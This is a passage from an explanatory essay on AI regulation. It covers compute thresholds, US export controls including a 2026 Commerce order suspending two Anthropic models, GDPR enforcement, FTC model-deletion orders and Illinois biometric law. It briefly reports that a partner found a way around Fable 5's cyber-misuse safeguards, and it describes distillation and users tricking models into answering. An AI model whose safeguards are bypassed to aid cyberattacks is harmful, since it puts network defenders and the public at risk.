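| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. |
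| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers must publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours. |

None of these laws forbids training a model above its threshold. The American threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report any training above it to the government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

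The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model is especially capable. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that it is not, and the Commission can designate an especially capable model that falls below the threshold. California's threshold is firmer, but the total counted against it includes the computing used for the developer's fine-tuning and other training after the first run.

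### How training thresholds age

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. As chips get faster and cheaper, a threshold chosen to cover a few of the most advanced models eventually covers many ordinary ones, as happened with MTOPS. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

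As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as those it was set to cover. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, developers could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the Californian and New York thresholds, to match a model that had taken 10²⁶ to train two years earlier. Raising a threshold to spare ordinary models would also exempt more of these efficient ones.

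Some powerful models never need to cross the threshold at all:

- Fine-tuning. Someone downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and spends another 10²² teaching it to break into computers. The total is still below 10²⁵. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model generally take on its developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original computation.
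- Distillation. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the computation. The RAISE Act, as New York legislators first passed it in 2025, also covered some distilled models.
- Computation at the time of use. A model may solve a harder problem if it works on it for an hour instead of a minute. This can cost a great deal of computing power, but none of it is training.

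The thresholds also depend on developers reporting their own figures. Ansari found that no government had an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records would help. In one line of research, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signs, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

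### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of these thresholds mostly accept that computing power is a rough guide to danger. They see a threshold as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until a model exists. A university laboratory or small company can usually tell from its budget, without paying a lawyer, that it is far below 10²⁵ operations. Computing power also depends on physical chips, which are easier to control than files, and Ansari adds that operations can be counted.

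This defence is convincing when crossing the threshold leads to tests and reports. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer loses some time and money, and in Europe can ask for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so the Commission's power to designate smaller models matters. The defence is weaker for export licences, where a mistake may leave a harmless customer waiting months for the chips it needs. A licensing threshold therefore needs more frequent revision, and the six-month wait that caught Apple's desktop in 1999 would be an even longer time for AI chips.

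## Export controls on AI models and on access to them

BIS used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in export law before California and New York adopted the same number. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least that many operations. According to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country. The rule made exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved customers, provided they kept the weights secure.

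The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers do not let the public download the weights, and it exempted those less powerful than the best models with published weights. Leaving out published weights makes sense, because a licence can't keep a file from foreigners once it is on public websites. But it also meant that a developer that would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could apparently have published them online without one.

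No exporter ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the main compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. Morrison Foerster report that BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. In the meantime, the government had used other powers to restrict two AI models.

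### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a specific item or transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without publishing it or asking for comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that the government had used these letters to block sales of AI chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

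Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. "Foreign person" covers most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, wherever they live, and the requirement also applied to foreign persons employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It kept its other models running.

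Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, later said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the licence requirement as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

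Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. It had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and outside organisations. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that withdrawing models over problems this small would stop new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was fair, transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

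The public evidence doesn't show who was right about the danger. The government had set no standard that Anthropic could have met or that would have applied to its competitors. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. A published standard would have made it easier to answer the suspicion of a political motive, which these facts don't prove.

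Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer released its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the order against Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

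### The powers that Commerce cited

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal provisions. One, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes. BIS could use this section if it learned that a Chinese agency was opening accounts under false names, but it is much harder to see how the section covers a software developer in Canada.

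The government's best answer is that a narrower order would fail because Anthropic can't reliably distinguish the Canadian from a Chinese officer using a Canadian's identity. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but they call a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". If uncertainty about customers were enough, BIS could use the section to require worldwide licences for almost any American service sold online.

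The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, expressly including informing a person that a licence is required. It fits the letter better than section 744.22 because it is not limited to particular countries. But it applies to technologies identified through a process that includes public notice and comment, and Commerce had apparently not put either model through such a process.

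Even if its power to require export licences was valid, Commerce still had to show that the models were items covered by the EAR and that giving people access to them was an export.

The first point is fairly easy to make for model weights. The EAR cover "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the definition includes the word "models". Mayer Brown note that this word dates from 1996 or earlier, so it was not meant to refer to AI models like Claude. They add that Commerce did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

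### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose Fable 5 runs on a server in Virginia and a woman in Toronto asks it to correct a contract. Her question and the answer cross the border, but the weights stay in Virginia. If she asks the same question from Boston while on a student visa, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed export rule, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

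Most of the dispute is about the word "release". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

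The BIS opinions that left rented computing power outside the export rules treated hosted software the same way. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, letting foreigners use commercial software on an American server was not an export as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

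The government's strongest reply is that foreigners could copy much of a model through distillation. The two-word spam filter from the beginning shows how answers can give a model away. Suppose its owner keeps the weights secret but tells anyone the score of any email:

- An email with neither word scores −3.0, which reveals the fixed number in the formula.
- An email with "free" once scores −0.9, so the weight for "free" is 2.1.
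- An email with "winner" once scores −1.6, so the weight for "winner" is 1.4.

Three questions were enough to reveal the whole model. This method would not recover the hundreds of billions of weights in a large language model that only returns text, but a competitor can send such a model an enormous number of prompts and train an imitation on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. The Commerce Department could argue that a rule against releasing technology does little if foreigners can extract most of the technology's value through an ordinary account.

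The deemed export rule counts against this argument because it leaves out object code, which a patient engineer can turn back into something like the source code. If a company can give a foreign colleague in Boston a whole program that he might take apart, it is hard to see why letting him put questions to a model should be a release. The comparison does not apply in the same way to users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. But the woman in Toronto does not receive any of the model's code. The risk of distillation might justify limits on customers who send millions of prompts, but she sends only a few a day.

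Commerce had a much better case for applying the control to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both regard weights as the clearest example of controllable technology in a model. But Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most engineers at American labs, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. That figure overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents and were free to continue working.

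### Single answers as controlled technology

Another theory avoids the problem of release by treating each answer as the export. If a model gives a user in Iran working instructions for making a controlled radar part, the user has plainly received them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers this case, because the definition of technology depends on what the information is for, not on whether a person wrote it. The article treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, since it decides who gets access. Civil penalties do not require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

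The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers against the arms-export rules, not the EAR, by asking them straightforward questions. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need a licence. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the results do not show how useful the information would be to a foreign army.

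The EAR do not apply to published information or software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard essay considers this exception a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak for the models themselves, because the public could use Fable 5 but not get a copy of it. It is stronger for a model's answer that repeats a textbook. Just Security's article argues that the exception may not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into something new, particularly since the model writes it for one person.

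This theory is more convincing than the claim that all access is a release, but it doesn't fit the June order well. Commerce restricted two named models without saying which answers or controlled items concerned it. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet are only potential access, which BIS had said was not a release.

The theory would also be very hard to apply to every answer. A company would have to classify the information, which can take an expert hours, and find out who was asking. The same technical advice might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Just Security's article therefore recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive subjects and more flexible ones elsewhere. Such a rule could require a company to block detailed help with missile guidance without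 requiring it to check the nationality of every user who wants a contract corrected.

### The Legion lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

A court might well have rejected the June order as it applied to ordinary users, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into products that draft documents and manage cases, and some of its developers worked from Canada.

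Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). In addition, it relied on a law that stops the President from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials", such as books and films. That law limits a different statute from the one Commerce had cited, so it might not have helped. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies in court, so Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

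Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still undecided, and Commerce could send another developer a similar letter.

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle part of the dispute by letting the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a separate version in December 2025 (the Senate's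 *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, because otherwise the House would not have needed to pass it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill would have given Commerce a much stronger legal basis in June. The government would no longer have had to treat an answer as a release, although it would still have had to show that the model was an item under the Act. The bill does not specify how dangerous a model must be or give its developer a hearing. Commerce would have to inform congressional committees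 of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

BIS took a more cautious legal route in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. The rule licenses the chips, so BIS does not have to treat a Chinese customer's login as an export. For models, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category, ECCN 0Y521, with technical limits that apply to all developers. A developer could then check a model against the limits before releasing it.

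### Hosted models and published weights

The June order took effect within hours because users had no copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and could reach them only through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. CEPA, a policy institute that works on European and American security, argues that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware. If Z.ai later discovered a dangerous flaw, it could delete the file and publish a corrected version, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. A government can require a licence before a developer publishes a model's weights, if free speech law allows it. After publication, the government can only pursue individual users or websites, as it could with PGP in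 the 1990s.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the American order, and argue that denying foreigners access to American models drives them towards Chinese ones. But developers spend months preparing a model like this, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and advertising of the release. They also report rapid growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In late 2024 these models made up less than 2% of the service's traffic, and in 2026 they made up about 61% of usage among the top models. Much of that growth must have come before June, and cheap models may be especially popular with OpenRouter's customers.

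Still, a foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 overnight now has a good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. If the US government issued orders like this often, it would push some foreign users towards models that neither the government nor the developer can control.

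## Data protection law and orders to delete models

Data protection law depends on whom the data describes, whereas export rules depend on what an item can do and where it is going. Data protection law can therefore make even a simple computation unlawful, such as sorting a mailing list by age. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers nearly everything an organisation does with personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. Storing or deleting a name counts as processing it. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the "controller", needs a legal basis before it starts.

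The GDPR also binds companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so someone who keeps friends' birthdays on a laptop has no duties under it.

### How the GDPR limits a computation

There are six legal bases, including consent, the performance of a contract and the controller's "legitimate interests". A gym can process its members' bank details because it needs them for the membership contract. Suppose it then wants to train a program on its door records to predict which members will cancel. Several rules limit what it can do:

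- Purpose limitation. The gym collected the records to control its door. It can't use them for an incompatible purpose, such as selling them to a health insurer, unless the members consent or a law allows it.
- Data minimisation. The program may need the number of visits each member makes in a week, but probably not names or exact times.
- Legitimate interests. If the gym has no consent, it must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must check that the members' interests do not outweigh its own. Members can object.
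- Impact assessments. Before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must assess the risks in writing and plan safeguards. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator, which can forbid the processing.
- The right to erasure. Members can demand deletion if the gym no longer needs their data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have withdrawn. There are exceptions, for example for legal claims and freedom of expression.

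Face recognition at the door would be harder to justify because the GDPR generally bans using biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles. A gym that never wrote down why it needed the door records may have broken the law for that reason alone, whereas a prosecutor under the CFAA has to prove that the accused lacked permission.

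For the most serious breaches, the highest possible fine is

maximum fine = the larger of €20 million and 4% of worldwide annual turnover

The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €3 billion could therefore pay up to €120 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €20 million. The caps are half as high for lesser breaches, such as skipping an impact assessment. Regulators must show that the company was at least negligent. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not assessed negligence, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

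### Automated decisions and credit scores

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

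A company does not necessarily avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no useful remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

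The ruling does not ban credit scoring. A score that a loan officer weighs seriously against other evidence may fall outside Article 22. But if the officer always follows the score, the officer's approval probably does not count as human involvement.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on a case where a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a long description of every step would be enough. The company might meet the requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information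 to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A company can manage these duties for a scoring formula with a dozen inputs. With a large neural network, it may be able to test how changing one input alters the result without being able to say why. A company that can't explain its decisions at all may have to use a simpler model, in which case Article 22 affects which programs it can run.

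### When a model contains personal data

It is less obvious how the GDPR applies to a file of model weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed this at Ireland's request in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data by asking it questions. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

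The two-word spam filter from the beginning would probably pass, since no one could learn anything about a sender from its three numbers. A language model that gives a private person's phone number when a user types the person's name would fail. Most large models are harder to judge, because a developer can test many prompts but not all of them.

The Board accepted that a developer may be able to rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for training a model. It suggested measures that could tip the balance in the developer's favour, including replacing real names with invented ones, skipping websites whose owners object to automated collection, and waiting to use the collected data so that people have time to opt out.

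If the training was unlawful, a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, but only if this is proportionate. It may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

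Suppose a start-up unlawfully trains a medical chatbot on posts from a patients' forum. The Board's opinion distinguishes three situations:

1. The model retains personal data and the start-up runs it. Whether running it is lawful depends on the facts, but the unlawful training counts against the start-up if it relies on legitimate interests.
2. The model retains personal data and a hospital runs it. The hospital should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The greater the risk to the patients, the more thorough the check should be.
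3. The start-up makes the model truly anonymous first. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation if it involves no personal data, and the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use.

The third outcome is odd, because the start-up can keep a valuable product it built by breaking the law. A regulator can still fine the start-up for the training. But if the aim is to protect the patients, there is little reason to destroy a model that reveals nothing about them.

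### OpenAI's fine in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT long before the Board's opinion. On 30 March 2023, after a data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then conditionally suspended the ban in April. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, in part because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, inform users properly or check their ages, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

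A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on any of these accusations (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. In February 2024, Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should have transferred the case to Ireland. She thought uncertainty would result if a regulator's powers depended on whether a violation had ended or was continuing, and noted that other national regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

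The judgment makes it clearer which regulator is in charge, but it also lets a company change its regulator mid-case by setting up a subsidiary. Ireland can still take over the investigation, but three years after the ban, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count seems to leave out the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, developer of the companion chatbot Replika. Even with that fine included, regulators have issued very few fines over generative AI.

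### Clearview AI and fines that nobody collects

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from public websites into a searchable database, which it sells mainly to police. Its case is much simpler than OpenAI's because it uses biometric data to identify people without their consent. France, Greece and Italy each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France later added €5.2 million because Clearview had not obeyed its order. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and issued four orders to end the violations, according to the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024). These fines total €95.7 million.

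Clearview has largely ignored them (Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations*). The company says it has no office or customers in the EU, so the GDPR does not apply to it (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). The regulators disagree, but Clearview has no bank account in Europe for them to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines. When Austria's regulator ordered the company to erase one man's data in 2023, the database reportedly held over 30 billion images (EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023)). By late 2025 it reportedly held over 60 billion.

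British tribunals have spent years on the preliminary question of whether the country's data protection law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, and a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that the Commissioner did have jurisdiction and sent Clearview's other objections back to the first tribunal (A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*). In December the higher tribunal gave Clearview permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)).

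Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator has considered holding the company's managers personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025, which could expose executives to prison (Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025)). Executives who want to visit Europe might worry more about being arrested there than about an unpaid fine.

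### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The package came with a promise to save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The package's AI Act amendments have been in force since July 2026, but the data protection changes are still a proposal. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027. The three institutions must then agree on a final text.

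The member states' text would add an article stating that legitimate interests can justify using personal data to develop and operate AI. People could still object to this use of their data. A training set could contain sensitive data, such as health records, only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to remove it. If removal were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute.

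In *AI*, noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and predicts that AI companies' profits would usually outweigh people's privacy. KIberblick interprets the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. That seems the better reading if the article keeps its reference to the existing legal basis, which includes this weighing. But noyb is right that a law naming AI as a legitimate purpose would make it harder for a regulator to rule against a developer.

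The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states refused, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They proposed that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name, would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. An AI developer that buys coded records could benefit considerably, although the records would become personal data again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify the people.

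### American orders to destroy models

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model or algorithm because it was built from unlawfully obtained data. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began issuing these orders before European regulators did. The FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

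| Company and year | What it had to destroy | Legal power | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data from a personality quiz, and any algorithms or equations derived from it | Section 5, deception | Written reports to the FTC |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data taken without consent, and models trained on users' faces | Section 5, deception | Sworn statement that it had deleted them |
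| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Data on children under 13 collected without parental consent, and models built with it | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, through a federal court | Sworn statement, with a court able to punish disobedience |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images from its face-recognition system, and models derived from them | Section 5, unfairness, through a federal court | Sworn statement, and written confirmation sought from other recipients of the images |
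| Avast, 2024 | Browsing records passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and algorithms derived from them | Section 5, unfairness and deception | Reports to the FTC and outside reviews of its privacy programme |

Everalbum told users of its photo storage app, Ever, that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. Everalbum also used their photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. If the FTC had ordered it to delete only the photos, the company would have kept that technology, which was the most valuable thing it had made from them.

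Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff had followed or accused innocent customers after false matches. The order also banned the chain for five years from using such systems for security. The owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, paid a $1.5 million penalty.

These orders go further than the EDPB's approach in that they require deletion of a model "derived in whole or in part" from unlawful data even if it reveals nothing about anyone. The FTC aims to take away the benefit of breaking the law, while the Board is mainly concerned with the risk to the people in the data. The American approach deters better, but it could be very harsh on a developer whose huge model learned from a few thousand unlawful records among billions.

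No court has had to decide how far the FTC can go in such cases. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest its case, and the other companies settled. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably contest one.

The weakest part of a deletion order is checking compliance. The FTC can demand records, and lying in a sworn statement is a crime, but an inspector can't prove that no copy of a file survives. It may also be hard to trace which later models were built using the banned one. A deletion order also does little harm to a company that already has a replacement model. Everalbum's owners, who had by then renamed the company Paravision, said they had already released a new model made without the customers' photos.

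### The Illinois biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that violate it, without waiting for a regulator to act. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, get their written consent, publish a schedule for destroying the data, and never sell it. The law exempts government agencies and many financial institutions.

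Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any further harm. In 2023 it held that every scan is a separate violation. Suppose an employer negligently fails to get written consent from 200 workers who clock in and out by fingerprint for 250 days. Counting each scan would give 200 × 2 × 250 × $1,000 = $100 million. The legislature changed this in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for the same kind of collection, which reduces the total to $200,000.

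Laws on biometric data have affected software. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging feature. Everalbum misled most of its users about face recognition, but it asked users for permission to use it in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, where such laws applied.

Illinois residents also got further against Clearview than European regulators did. Clearview couldn't ignore the Illinois plaintiffs, because it had assets within reach of American courts. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. Another settlement, which a federal judge approved in 2025, gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company because it could not afford a large payment. The stake, which lawyers estimated could be worth over $50 million, gives some of the people whose photos Clearview had collected a financial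 interest in its success.

### Evidence on costs and benefits

Economists have measured the GDPR's costs mostly by comparing European companies with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández, Li and Peng (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud company and found that EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to comparable American firms. They estimated that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is some of the best evidence that a privacy law can reduce how much computing people do, although it covers only one provider's customers.

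Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. They used an economic model to estimate that the GDPR would reduce users' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate is less certain than the fall in app numbers because it depends on the model's assumptions and does not count what users gain in privacy.

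The costs may also fall more heavily on small firms. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics companies, for EU visitors, according to a study of more than 27,000 sites (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023). The sites tended to keep the largest providers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. The number of providers they used had recovered by the end of 2018.

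Supporters reply that the law was meant to have some of these effects. If a company stores 26% less data, a thief has less to steal, and many of the apps that disappeared may have been collecting data they didn't need. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) found that the number of visitors one firm could track on European travel websites fell by about 12.5%, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse. But privacy has no market price, and people rarely learn about leaks that were prevented. The studies therefore measure the law's harms much better than its benefits, and they can't show that the GDPR did more harm than good.

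The record on enforcement is weak. An analysis of official figures by noyb, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, found that only 1.3% of cases before EU regulators from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. That figure understates what regulators do, because they can settle a complaint without a fine. Headline totals, such as the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that PPC Land mentions, make enforcement look stronger than it is. The annulled Amazon fine alone was about a tenth of that amount, and Clearview's fines are mostly unpaid.

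### Continuing duties instead of a flat ban

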